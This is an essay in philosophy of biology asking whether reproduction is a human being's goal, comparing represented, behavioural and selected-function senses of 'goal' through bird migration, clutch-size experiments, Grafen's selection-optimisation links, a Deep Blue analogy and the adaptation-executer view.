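# Is reproduction the goal of a human being? Organisms, replicators and programs compared

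## What the claim says and what "goal" can mean

Through natural selection, some inherited traits become common in a population because their bearers leave more offspring than others do. This is the accepted explanation of why living things are suited to the way they live. Many people also take it to mean that a human being is a program whose goal, since life began billions of years ago, has been to reproduce. Biologists sometimes write in a similar way. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) quotes the biologist Derek Roff's statement that "the primary goal of any organism is to reproduce". The evolutionary biologist G. C. Williams wrote in *The Scientific Study of Adaptation* that adaptations have "only one ultimate goal", which is to perpetuate the genes responsible for them as far as possible. The philosopher Marc Lange (2006) objected to this kind of language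 when someone asked on a philosophy website whether the ability to think had hidden humans' ultimate goal from them, given that some people now choose not to have children. Lange replied that traits do spread when their bearers produce more fertile offspring, but that this does not make reproduction a creature's "ultimate goal".

The popular description makes three claims, and each could be true without the others. The first is that a human being is a program, an idea about how bodies and brains work that has a respectable history in biology. The second is that the program's goal is to reproduce, which could mean that the program aims at reproduction or that reproduction is what it is for. The third is that this goal has lasted for billions of years. No human being is that old, so the goal may belong to something older than any organism, or each generation may acquire it afresh. It is also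 possible that nothing has held a goal all that time and only the conditions for leaving descendants have stayed the same.

### Selection, fitness and adaptation

Suppose the wolves in a region differ in leg length, pups tend to resemble their parents in this, and long-legged wolves catch prey that other wolves narrowly miss. The better-fed wolves raise more pups, the pups inherit genes for long legs, and the next generation has slightly longer legs on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry uses long-legged wolves to illustrate a single cycle of natural selection. Repeated cycles can explain adaptation. An earlier version of the entry defines natural selection as "differential reproduction due to differential fitness" in a common environment, which means that some types leave more descendants than others living under the same conditions because they are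 fitter.

That definition depends on what "fitter" means. If the fit are those who leave the most offspring, then "the fitter leave more offspring" is true by definition and explains nothing. The standard philosophical solution, covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness, is to treat fitness as a propensity. A long-legged wolf killed by lightning before breeding leaves no pups, but long-legged wolves are still the fitter type. Fitness is therefore the expected contribution of a type of organism or gene to later generations. Biologists estimate this quantity, and wolves don't need to know about it.

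An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped its past bearers leave descendants, so a trait can be an adaptation even if it does its present bearers no good. A replicator is anything that is copied and whose own nature affects how often it is copied. The usual example is a gene. A gene for long legs can pass down many generations unaltered, whereas a wolf is a poor example of a replicator because each pup is a new mixture of two parents. "Reproduce" can therefore mean that an organism has young or that a gene is copied, and the organism and the gene need not have the same goal.

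### How a behaviour works and why it evolved

The biologist Ernst Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire set off south on the night of 25 August, and gave four answers. The bird eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter. It has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to certain signals, and the screech owl nesting beside it lacks this constitution. The shortening days had made its body ready to leave. And on that day a cold air mass arrived with northerly winds. Mayr called the day length and the weather, acting on the bird's physiology, *proximate* causes, which explain how the behaviour comes about in this individual. He called the winter food shortage and the inherited constitution *ultimate* causes, which explain why the species came to have the behaviour.

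All four answers are correct, but people who give different ones can think they disagree. Mayr's example involved the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb objected, citing work by another researcher, Gudernatsch, that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes it grow legs at any age, even when it is far too young to live on land. Loeb was explaining the mechanism, while the earlier writers were explaining the history.

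The claim that reproduction is the goal of a human being invites the same confusion. Someone who says her goal is to catch a train is giving a proximate explanation of why she is running. In biology, reproduction is usually part of an ultimate explanation. There is plenty of evidence that human traits evolved because they aided reproduction, and it is easy to mistake this for evidence about the goals humans pursue.

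### Five meanings of "goal"

A *represented goal* is an inner state that stands for an outcome and guides the choice of actions toward it. When a person walks to the kitchen for a glass of water, something in their head stands for the water and steers their walking. Psychologists often use "goal" in this sense. *GOALIATH*, a paper on the theory of goal-directed behaviour, cites a definition of goals as "internal representations of desired states". The inner state need not be conscious. A swallow flying south has warmer country as its represented goal only if some state of its brain stands for that country and its choice of heading depends on that state.

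A swallow that has made the journey before may well have such a state. It is less clear whether a bird on its first migration does, and the best evidence comes from other species. Young birds that travel without older guides are usually thought to follow a "clock-and-compass" programme, which Chernetsov and Utvenko review in *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going* (2025). The bird sets out at a certain age, flies on one heading for a set number of days, then on another for another set number, and eventually stops. Nothing in this programme represents the destination. The bird arrives because birds with badly wrong programmes tended to leave no young. Chernetsov and Utvenko think this account is too simple for many species. They cite evidence that first-time migrants can partly check their position against inherited information, perhaps by magnetic cues.

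A *behavioural goal* is an end state that a system reaches from many starting points and despite disturbance, regardless of what goes on inside it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose 1977 account Okasha discusses, identified two marks of such a goal. Plasticity means that the system can reach the end state by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means that it compensates when something pushes it off course. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent. One can look for both marks in a migrating bird by moving it.

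Between 1948 and 1962, the ornithologist A. C. Perdeck caught more than 14,000 starlings on autumn passage through the Netherlands and sent them by aeroplane to Switzerland and Spain. Recovered rings showed that the adults eventually turned northwest, toward the wintering grounds they presumably knew. The juveniles flew on roughly southwest, as they would have done from the Netherlands, and ended up in southern France and Spain. In *Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations*, Pot, Visser and colleagues (2024) re-examined the records to see whether the juveniles had simply joined local flocks. They had not, since starlings ringed in Switzerland took a more southerly course and regularly crossed to North Africa, which the displaced juveniles did not do. So an adult starling's behavioural goal is a place, while a juvenile's is at most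 a heading that it holds for a time, even though both arrive in the same region in an ordinary autumn.

A well-known problem with Nagel's marks is that they fit things hardly anyone would credit with a goal. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom, and it returns there after a nudge. Nagel added a further requirement, "orthogonality", to exclude outcomes that follow from simple physical law. Okasha calls this requirement somewhat obscure and judges that no version of the account has solved the problem. Nor has any version explained how a system can pursue something that no longer exists, as a salmon does when its native stream has dried up, or how to pick out one goal from a process that has several results. The last problem matters a good deal for the claim about reproduction. A swallow that reaches its winter quarters reaches both warmth and insects. Watching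 it fly will not show which of them, if either, the flight is directed at, so someone has to separate them by experiment.

The *selected function* of a trait is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. Hearts pump blood and also generate pressure waves, but only pumping is their selected function, because ancestral hearts spread by pumping well. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, object that a new mutation which lets a bacterium digest a new sugar is useful at once, yet has no selected function until selection has acted on it. They prefer to define a function as a regular contribution to survival, development, reproduction or helping others. Their objection has force if selected function is meant to cover everything biologists mean by "function". It matters less for claims about a trait's history, such as "kept for billions of years".

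The selected function of the swallow's flight south is presumably the one Mayr gave for his warbler, escape from a winter without insects. That function doesn't depend on the direction, as one population of barn swallows shows. North American barn swallows normally winter in South America, but in 1980 a few of them nested there, under a bridge in Buenos Aires Province. *Rapid expansion overcomes inbreeding in cross-hemisphere colonization of Barn Swallows* (Gómez-Bahamón, Areta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the population they founded now breeds from the Atlantic to the Pacific coast and flies north, to northern South America, when the southern winter comes. Gómez-Bahamón and colleagues found no fixed genetic differences between these birds and their North American relatives.

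Biologists also use "goal" as shorthand. An *as-if goal* is an outcome that an observer can usefully describe a system as pursuing, whether or not the system represents it. Okasha's example is "Swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold." As an evolutionary explanation, the sentence describes how migration benefited ancestral swallows and implies nothing about any swallow's mind. In the same shorthand, worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they "want" the queen's offspring reared instead, though Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for that kind of wanting. Biologists extend the shorthand to the whole animal when they describe its feeding, mating and migrating as means to one end, usually fitness or inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effect on its relatives' reproduction.

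Finally, "goal" can mean the *selection criterion*, the property that determines what a process keeps or copies. A sieve keeps pebbles wider than its mesh, though the pebbles don't aim to be wide. Among swallows, the inherited variants that tend to become common are those whose bearers leave more descendants, whether the variants affect migratory heading, feathers or song. Escaping winter hunger is the function of one trait, the migratory heading, but the criterion is the same for all of them. It belongs to the process that sorts swallows over generations, and a biologist could state it correctly without examining any bird's brain.

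### Plankton, light and predators

In most familiar cases a behaviour's goal and its function look the same, but in 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright found a case where they seem to differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day. According to Wright, the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can confirm with artificial lamps. He says its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

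Okasha accepts the general point but corrects the biology. Light is the main cue, but the advantage probably comes from something associated with light, such as avoiding predators. Current research supports the correction. *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton* (Dickerson, Jechow and colleagues, 2026) describes light as the primary proximate factor. The animals sink by day, away from harmful ultraviolet and from predators that hunt by sight, and rise at night into warmer water with more food. *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche* adds that they commonly stay below the depth at which light passes a threshold, and that they adjust quickly, even to a passing cloud. If so, a bright lamp over a tank without fish should still send them down, away from their food, even though they are in no danger. Their behavioural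 goal is dim water. The selected function of seeking it is to avoid being eaten, but in that tank reaching dim water would not serve that function.

Only so much can be concluded from such cases. Okasha points out that when the benefit is a later consequence of the goal, rather than something that merely accompanies it, the choice of which link to call "the" function is partly a matter of convention. The plankton are arguably close to being such a case, since dim water is part of what hides them from fish. A swallow that flies south finds insects, which lets it survive the winter and breed in spring. Each of those steps raised the fitness of ancestral swallows, and a biologist could reasonably call any of them the function of the flight. Reproduction, by the bird or by its relatives, comes at the end of every chain of this kind, so "it is for reproduction" can safely be said of any adaptation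 but does little to distinguish one from another.

### Testing for a represented goal

Very simple mechanisms can produce flexible behaviour. Okasha describes *Portia*, a hunting spider that appears to survey the ground carefully, then detours around obstacles to reach prey it can no longer see. Experiments showed that it was following a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view. Behaviour that looks clever is therefore not enough to show that an animal represents a goal.

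The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests of whether an animal is acting to get something or out of habit, usually run on a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. In one, the experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat, for instance by letting it eat its fill, and then gives it the lever again. If the rat presses as much as before, its pressing does not depend on the food's current value to it. The other test changes what the lever does. In the version that *The three principles of action* describes, pressing now stops the food from arriving. A rat that was pressing to get food will give up in both tests, while one that presses out of habit, because the sight of the lever triggers the movement, will carry on.

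*Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these requirements the desire criterion and the belief criterion, and requires both. A rat might press less after the food has lost its value only because it now dislikes the whole cage. The change counts as goal-directed only if it depends on what the rat has learned about the result of pressing. *Actions and Habits* also describes goal-directed action and habit as parallel systems whose effects add up, so both can contribute to a single bout of pressing. Okasha finds the belief criterion too strict, because an animal might act from something like beliefs and desires and still be unable to learn which of its actions causes which reward. Meeting both criteria is therefore strong evidence that an animal represents a goal, while failing to meet them is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

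Migration is harder to test this way, but some cage experiments come close. Chernetsov and Utvenko report on 35 young pied flycatchers that researchers had hand-fed indoors from the age of three days, with no view of the sky. In autumn the birds went into small funnel-shaped cages that show which way a bird is trying to go. Their average heading was 178 degrees, almost due south, though individuals varied a good deal. They already had food, and hopping in the funnel did not bring them closer to Africa. A rat that kept pressing under comparable conditions would seem to be acting out of habit. The comparison is loose, since the flycatchers had never experienced the outcome whose value an experimenter would need to change.

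### The same sentence, true and false

A woman who decided at twenty never to have children, and has kept to the decision, does not have reproduction as a represented goal. It is not a behavioural goal either, because she acts to prevent pregnancy when it becomes possible. But reproduction is the selected function of her ovaries and womb, and she carries her genes because a very long line of earlier bearers left descendants. Whether it is useful to describe her as if she were pursuing fitness may depend on which of her traits one wants to explain. "Her goal is to reproduce" is false as a report of what she is trying to do, though it is true as a loose statement about what those organs are for. A woman who goes from one fertility clinic to the next has the same organs with the same history, but for her the sentence is also true as a report of what she is trying to do.

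Williams and Lange can both be right, because Williams ascribed the goal to adaptations and Lange declined to ascribe it to the creature that has them. Whether the goal can be billions of years old also depends on which sense of "goal" is meant. A selection criterion can be as old as copying, but a represented goal can't be older than the first things able to represent an outcome.

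## The view that organisms are in effect trying to reproduce

Roff's sentence about the "primary goal of any organism" comes from *Evolution of Life Histories*, his 1992 book on how organisms divide their lives between growing and breeding. He then says that the first "decision" an organism must make is when to start reproducing, and the quotation marks are his. A trout doesn't deliberate about when to breed, but biologists can still treat the age of first breeding as a choice. An animal that waits may grow larger, but it may also die before it breeds. A biologist can therefore work out which age would leave the most descendants, then check whether real animals first breed at about that age.

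Okasha cites other evolutionary biologists who write this way. Stuart West and Andy Gardner describe maximising inclusive fitness as the "objective" of an organism's social behaviour. Alan Grafen, a theoretical biologist at Oxford, describes an organism's phenotype (its body and behaviour) as an "instrument" that the organism uses "in pursuit of a maximand". A maximand is a quantity that someone is trying to make as large as possible.

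Biologists who hold this view are describing an as-if goal. They suppose that selection has given a wasp roughly the traits it would choose if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The claim is substantial because biologists can use it to predict a trait before measuring it.

### How many eggs a bird should lay

The best-known predictions of this kind concern clutch size, the number of eggs a bird lays in one nesting attempt. *Clutch Size* (Godfray, Partridge and Harvey, 1991) traces the modern work to the ornithologist David Lack in the 1940s. Many biologists at the time thought that birds laid few enough eggs to keep the population from exhausting its food. Lack argued that selection among individuals would normally outweigh selection among populations, so a bird should lay the number of eggs that gives it the most surviving young. That number is limited because parents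 can bring only so much food to the nest.

Some invented figures illustrate the prediction. Suppose that a chick's chance of surviving to breed is 20 per cent, minus one percentage point for every chick in the nest. A brood of 8 then produces 8 × 0.12 = 0.96 breeding adults on average, a brood of 10 produces 10 × 0.10 = 1.00, and a brood of 12 produces 12 × 0.08 = 0.96. A bird trying to leave as many descendants as possible would therefore lay 10 eggs rather than 12.

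*The individual optimization of fitness* (Pettifor et al., 2001) tested a refined version of this idea on great tits. Some pairs are in better condition than others and can feed more chicks, so the best clutch size should differ between pairs, and each pair should do best with the number of eggs it laid. Over ten years, the researchers followed 1,392 nests and added or removed chicks in 575 of them. Nests with at least two more chicks than eggs laid fledged an average of 10.96 young, compared with 8.68 for nests within one chick of the original clutch and 5.68 for nests with at least two fewer.

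The birds could have fledged more chicks by laying more eggs, but the chicks in enlarged broods were lighter, and selection depends on how many young survive to join the breeding population. By that measure, the best brood size was only 0.42 chicks larger than the pair's own clutch, a difference that Pettifor and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from zero. Enlarged broods did not do significantly better than unaltered ones in any year. The parents' own survival did not depend on how many chicks they had to raise.

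The experiment also helps explain why clutches are not getting larger over the generations, even though most studies, according to Godfray and colleagues, find that birds with larger clutches leave more young. One explanation they give is that well-fed birds both lay more eggs and raise more chicks, but their offspring do not inherit being well fed. The great tits fit this explanation, because when different pairs had to raise broods of the same size, those that had originally laid more eggs did better, so a pair in poor condition would gain nothing by laying more eggs.

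Other results fit the hypothesis less well. *Is clutch size individually optimized*, a 1999 study of another set of great tit data, found weak evidence for it overall. The study measured three components of fitness over three years, and in two of the years one component varied as predicted. Godfray and colleagues report that in most bird experiments the natural clutch is either the most productive one or slightly smaller. A slightly smaller clutch makes sense if raising a large brood wears the parents out and prevents them from raising a later one. In the few experiments on invertebrates, clutches were considerably smaller than the most productive size. Assuming that a bird is trying to leave descendants therefore gives a good first estimate of its clutch size, but biologists sometimes need to correct it after measuring how raising a brood affects the parents.

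### Grafen's links between selection and optimisation

Ecologists often assume that there is a general reason to expect selection to produce organisms that behave like maximisers. Birch quotes several of their textbooks in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, and reports that most population geneticists, who study how genes become common or rare, doubt that anyone could justify the assumption. Grafen, in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, describes this as a gulf between two groups of biologists, and his "formal Darwinism" project is an attempt to bridge it.

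Grafen starts with two pieces of mathematics. One is the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of an inherited quantity. In the simple form he uses, it reads:

change in average p = covariance of w and p ÷ average w

Here w is an individual's number of offspring and p is an inherited score, such as the share of the individual's copies of a gene that are of a certain type. The covariance measures the extent to which individuals with higher scores have more offspring. Suppose four aphids reproduce by cloning. Two carry a certain gene (p = 1) and have three offspring each, and two lack it (p = 0) and have one offspring each. Average w is 2, average p is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.5. Dividing the covariance by average w shows that average p should rise by 0.25. Six of the eight offspring carry the gene, so average p does rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

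The other piece is an optimisation program, which economists use to model rational choice. It consists of a set of options and a quantity to maximise, and its solution is the option that yields the most of that quantity. For a great tit, the options might be clutch sizes, and the quantity would be the bird's expected fitness relative to the rest of the population.

Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, connects selection to optimisation through two definitions. A population has "scope for selection" if some inherited score could become more common, which requires individuals to differ in fitness. It has "potential for positive selection" if selection would favour some available phenotype, even if no individual has it yet. Grafen proves that a population has neither if and only if every individual has the best available phenotype. If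 all individuals fall short equally, there is potential but no scope. If some are fitter than others, there is scope, and the frequency of each gene changes according to its covariance with fitness. Grafen concludes that biologists have a secure logical basis for saying that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising fitness.

The proofs rest on strong assumptions. They assume that there is no mutation and that each of an animal's two copies of a gene has an equal chance of reaching its offspring. They also assume that all individuals face the same problem, so two animals that swapped phenotypes would also swap fitness. In the 2002 version, fitness also cannot depend on what other individuals do. Grafen later allowed for social behaviour by making the quantity maximised inclusive fitness, which is the goal West and Gardner name. His proofs still assume that an option's value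 does not depend on how common it is. Gardner and a colleague suggested treating the current make-up of the population as part of the environment, but then the best option may change from one generation to the next.

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show what biologists want them to show. His main objection is that a population can reach a stable equilibrium without its members being optimal. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria. People with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia, and people with none have no protection. If one in ten copies of the gene is the sickle-cell type, random mating gives 18 per cent of people the best combination, 81 per cent no protection and 1 per cent the disease. In a malarial region, selection can keep a population at a mixture like this, even though most people lack the best available phenotype.

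A population can also be optimal but not stay that way. If everyone had exactly one copy of the gene, there would be neither scope nor potential for selection, yet about half of the next generation would have two copies or none. Grafen himself has pointed out both kinds of case. The proofs also don't show that selection moves a population toward an optimum. In some populations, types displace one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, without bringing the population any closer to the best phenotype.

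The biologist Peter Hammerstein responds to the sickle-cell case by comparing an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before its final one. Sooner or later, a mutation might arise that protects against malaria without causing anaemia, and it would then spread through the population. Birch answers that this depends on how readily the right mutations arise and how long the environment stays the same, so biologists have to investigate each trait separately. Grafen's proofs exclude mutation, so they can't help answer this question.

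Okasha and Paternotte, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, are broadly sympathetic to Grafen's aims, and Birch also thinks the links may be valuable in other ways. He suggests working backwards from cases where a trait comes close to maximising fitness. The great tits' clutches look like such a case, and if they are, something about the birds' past environment, mating and genetics must have made it possible. The idea that organisms behave as if they were trying to reproduce then has to be established trait by trait, because it does not follow from the theory of natural selection alone.

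### The comparison with Deep Blue

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks there is no sharp difference between an as-if goal and a real one. He uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires, and he holds that the only question worth asking is whether doing so helps. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that the line is not sharp, but adds that there can still be clear cases on either side of it. The hunting spider *Portia* is a clear case of an animal without the plan that its behaviour suggests.

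A commenter named Tim Tyler applied similar reasoning to people in a series of online discussions. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Tyler said that the function Deep Blue used to judge positions had thousands of elements, none of which referred to winning, but that the simplest way to understand the machine was still that it was trying to win. He thought that organisms are trying to reproduce in the same sense, and that it makes little difference whether anything in their brains represents reproduction.

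Tyler said that organisms maximise *expected* fitness. Deep Blue was still trying to win in the games it lost. Likewise, people who use contraception live in an environment that their ancestors never met, and Tyler took the resulting childlessness to reflect mistaken expectations about the world. He added that contraception doesn't always reduce fitness, since it can help couples stay together or invest more in fewer children. He also rejected John Tooby and Leda Cosmides's contrast between executing adaptations and maximising fitness. In his view, executing adaptations is how organisms behave and maximising fitness is why, just as a chess program maximises its prospects by executing instructions.

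### Winning in Deep Blue's search

Deep Blue looked ahead through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on, and scored the position at the end of each line. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose the move best for itself. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, explains that a computer with enough power would need only three scores: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It could follow every line to the end of the game and pick a move that led to the best result. Chess has far too many lines for that, so real programs stop early and estimate how good the position is.

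Tyler is mostly right about this estimate. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe it as essentially a sum of values for about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on an open file or a king without shelter. The team set most of these values by hand, and changed some between games of the 1997 match because they wanted the machine to win. Human desires resemble these values in one respect, which is that they need not refer to the result they promote. Selection favoured desires according to their effects on reproduction, so a taste for sugar could spread without referring to descendants, much as the value of a rook does not refer to checkmate.

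But Deep Blue also used actual results directly in its search wherever it could recognise them. A draw scored zero, adjusted by a table the designers called "contempt" so that the machine would seek or avoid draws depending on the opponent and the state of the match. Databases covered every position with five or fewer pieces, and some with six, and recorded whether each was lost. When the search reached one of these positions, the known result was the main part of its score and the estimate only broke ties. According to Hsu, even the chips that calculated the estimate stored which endings with a king and pawn against a lone king were wins.

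Deep Blue therefore had inner states that stood for the result of the game and guided its choice of moves, which counts as a represented goal by the definition used for animals. In practice it relied mostly on the patterns, because its search usually stopped long before the end of the game. A three-minute search covered every line to a depth of about 12 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and followed some forcing lines to about 40. Campbell and colleagues report that only one game of the 1997 match came near an ending that needed the databases. But a known result took precedence over the patterns, so Deep Blue would choose a drawn position over a lost one however well placed its rooks were in the lost one.

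A human brain would have a counterpart if it contained a state that represented the person's contribution to later generations and overrode hunger, love, ambition and fear of pain when they conflicted with it. People's behaviour gives little sign of such a state. They can certainly represent having a child, and the woman visiting fertility clinics acts on that representation with great persistence. But to want fitness, she would also have to count grandchildren and weight her nephews by relatedness. The desire for a child is also only one of several, and for many people the others outweigh it. A biologist may understand inclusive fitness perfectly, and so represent it, without this affecting how many children she has.

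### What "expected" can mean

Tyler's argument depends heavily on the word "expected", which has more than one meaning. Biologists use it for an average over the ways a life might turn out. In that sense, a fertile woman who takes the pill for thirty years has a lower expected fitness than she would have without it, so she is not maximising it. "Expected" might instead refer to what she herself expects. But she expects not to become pregnant, and she is usually right, so her childlessness does not come from a mistake that better information would correct.

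The comparison with Deep Blue fails because a person can learn that an action prevents reproduction and still continue it. If Deep Blue is about to capture a knight and a deeper search shows that the capture loses the game, it plays a different move. A woman who learns exactly how the pill works keeps taking it, and may take it more regularly. Researchers use the same kind of test to distinguish goal-directed lever-pressing from habit in rats.

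Tyler could say that the expectation belongs to her desires. Sexual desire evolved when sex often led to children, so it "expects" that it still does. He said something similar about plants, which mostly "expect" the world to resemble the one their ancestors lived in. Used this way, the word describes the conditions under which a trait evolved. That may be a correct ultimate explanation, in Mayr's sense, of why she has the desire, but it gives no reason to think she is trying to have children now.

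Tyler's critics also complained that his theory could accommodate anything. On this theory, people with many children are maximising expected fitness, and so are people with none, but with faulty expectations. One critic pointed out that even the suicide of a childless teenager could be described in these terms. Tyler answered that biologists never meant adaptive explanations to cover every case, and that injury, disease and unfamiliar surroundings produce exceptions without making the explanations empty. This is a fair defence of the study of adaptation. The great tit researchers said in advance which brood size should do best and how they would measure success, so their results could have proved them wrong. But the claim that a childless person is maximising expected fitness can't be tested in this way unless someone states beforehand which expectations she has and what would change them.

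Tyler also appealed to a result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which he took to show that any agent whose choices are consistent enough can be modelled as maximising *some* quantity. This doesn't help show that the quantity is fitness, because a person whose choices fit a desire for comfort, friendship and interesting work is also consistent.

That leaves Dennett's question of whether the description is useful. Tyler pointed to how men react when someone threatens their son or sleeps with their wife. His critic replied that love and jealousy already explain these reactions, and that once we know about those feelings, fitness doesn't help predict what a particular man will do. Another participant said that self-preservation and a liking for novelty would predict far more of his own behaviour than a goal of reproducing would. Fitness helps when we ask why people have such feelings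 at all, or when a biologist is studying a trait that nobody has yet measured.

### Unity of purpose

Okasha argues that biologists have reason to speak of an organism's goal as well as the functions of its traits, because a function belongs to a single trait and a goal belongs to the whole organism. A meerkat's alarm call has a function, but it is the meerkat that "wants" to warn its companions. Attributing a goal to the animal implies that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall end. Okasha calls this unity of purpose, by analogy with people, whose goals we can understand only if their aims are reasonably consistent and their actions tend to further them.

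He gives three cases in which the unity partly breaks down. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm bearing a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer viable sperm than other males. The trait harms the fly, but it spread because it benefits the X chromosome, which all the surviving sperm carry. The male's sperm production therefore works against the reproduction that his courtship promotes. A biologist who assumed that everything about the fly served its reproduction would not understand why the sperm were being destroyed.

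In the second case, a parasite causes the conflict. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip. A sheep is then more likely to swallow the ant, a step the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. The ant still forages in ways that further its own survival and reproduction, so it behaves as if it had two incompatible goals.

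The third case is hypothetical, though Okasha thinks it is not far-fetched. A gene makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could spread, presumably because the surviving pups, which all carry it, would get more milk. Selection would favour genes elsewhere in the genome that suppressed it. An evolutionary biologist could explain why the killing evolved, but could not explain it as something the mouse "wants", because it leaves her with fewer surviving offspring.

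The fly also violates one of Grafen's assumptions. His proofs require each copy of a gene to have an equal chance of reaching the next generation, and the sperm-killing gene spreads by making those chances unequal. So Grafen's mathematical argument for treating an organism as a maximiser and Okasha's philosophical condition for doing so both fail when genes within one body can gain at each other's expense.

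Okasha nevertheless thinks the idiom is worth keeping. Conflict within the genome is common, but organisms have evolved ways of suppressing it. For example, the two copies of a gene usually have an equal chance of entering a sperm or egg, and offspring inherit some cell components from only one parent. These mechanisms work well most of the time, so the traits of most organisms largely serve one end. Calling reproduction the organism's goal draws attention to this shared end, which a biologist who lists the function of each trait separately will miss.

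The unity Okasha describes is among evolved traits. A woman's ovaries, womb and appetite for food may meet his condition as well as a great tit's organs do, whatever she has decided about children. But her decision to take the pill is not an evolved trait, and showing that her organs work together for reproduction does not show that the decision serves it too.

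## The view that people pursue other ends that once led to reproduction

If a woman's decision to take the pill does not serve reproduction, it must serve other things she wants, such as her work, her health or an untroubled sex life. Some evolutionary psychologists think that nearly all human action is like this, because selection gave people many particular desires that tended to result in children in the past, but never a desire for fitness. The anthropologists Donald Symons and John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides did most to develop this position. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An organism executes an adaptation when it does what an inherited mechanism makes it do in its present circumstances, whether or not this still leads to descendants.

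Tooby and Cosmides imagine a woman, Susan, who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers would ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism, if any, makes human beings like salt, and how it suited the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the long period before farming. Tyler thought this contrast confused how organisms behave with why they behave that way, but the two approaches predict different behaviour once the surroundings have changed.

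### From past averages to present desires

An animal inherits the results of past selection at conception, and selection cannot then adjust its behaviour to suit the situation it is in. Selection made a gene common if its bearers left more descendants on average, over many generations, in whatever conditions they met. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, call those conditions the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". The term refers to a statistical summary of past conditions, weighted by how common each one was and how much it affected fitness, rather than to a place such as the African savannah.

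An animal cannot adjust its behaviour by checking its own fitness, because fitness lies in the future. It cannot sense how many grandchildren will follow from eating a fruit or running from a noise. It can only detect cues, such as darkness, which signals that it might not notice an ambush in time. Selection could therefore favour animals that responded to cues associated with past reproductive success. In animals able to plan, it could also favour desires for things they could recognise when they got them. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson call such things "fitness tokens". They are proxies for fitness because pursuing them reliably led to descendants under past conditions.

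When conditions change, the proxy may stop leading to descendants, but the desire for it remains. Tooby and Cosmides illustrate this with the Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy and later showed little sexual interest in one another. They attribute this to a mechanism that dampens people's sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in their first years of life. Among foragers, those companions were often brothers and sisters, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. In a kibbutz, it put people off suitable partners. Someone whose goal was to have healthy children, and who knew these companions were unrelated, would have had no reason to avoid them.

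### Sugar, fat and the screwdriver

The taste for sugar and fat went through the same steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, describes its history in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Fifty thousand years ago, calories were scarce. People who liked sweet and fatty food ate more of it and left more descendants, so genes for that taste spread through the population. A person biting into an apple could not tell whether it would help them have grandchildren, but could tell that it was sweet. Their taste receptors were connected to brain circuits that made them want more, so they looked for more apples. In rich countries calories are now so plentiful that they do harm, but the receptors have not changed.

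Yudkowsky adds that nobody deliberately trying to maximise fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This goes too far, since one cookie is unlikely to affect how many children anyone has. His suggestion that chocolate leads to weight gain, then fewer dates, then fewer children is a guess.

Saccharin, which Tooby and Cosmides mention, is a better example. It tastes sweet but provides no nourishment, and many people choose it for that reason. By the test used on lever-pressing rats, someone who wanted sweetness only for the calories would lose interest in saccharin on learning that it has none. Many people know this and still want it, so they want the sweet taste for itself.

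A proxy can also fail outside industrial societies. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, cites research on the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, to whom tobacco and cannabis were new. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked, which clearly harmed their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked home the same day for a supply that would last twelve hours. Heavy smokers passed up chances to earn food and goods, and Efe men with fewer goods were less likely to marry. Symons sees no reason to expect smoking to be adaptive, since the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved without them. A biologist who expects behaviour to raise fitness would have to look for some hidden benefit.

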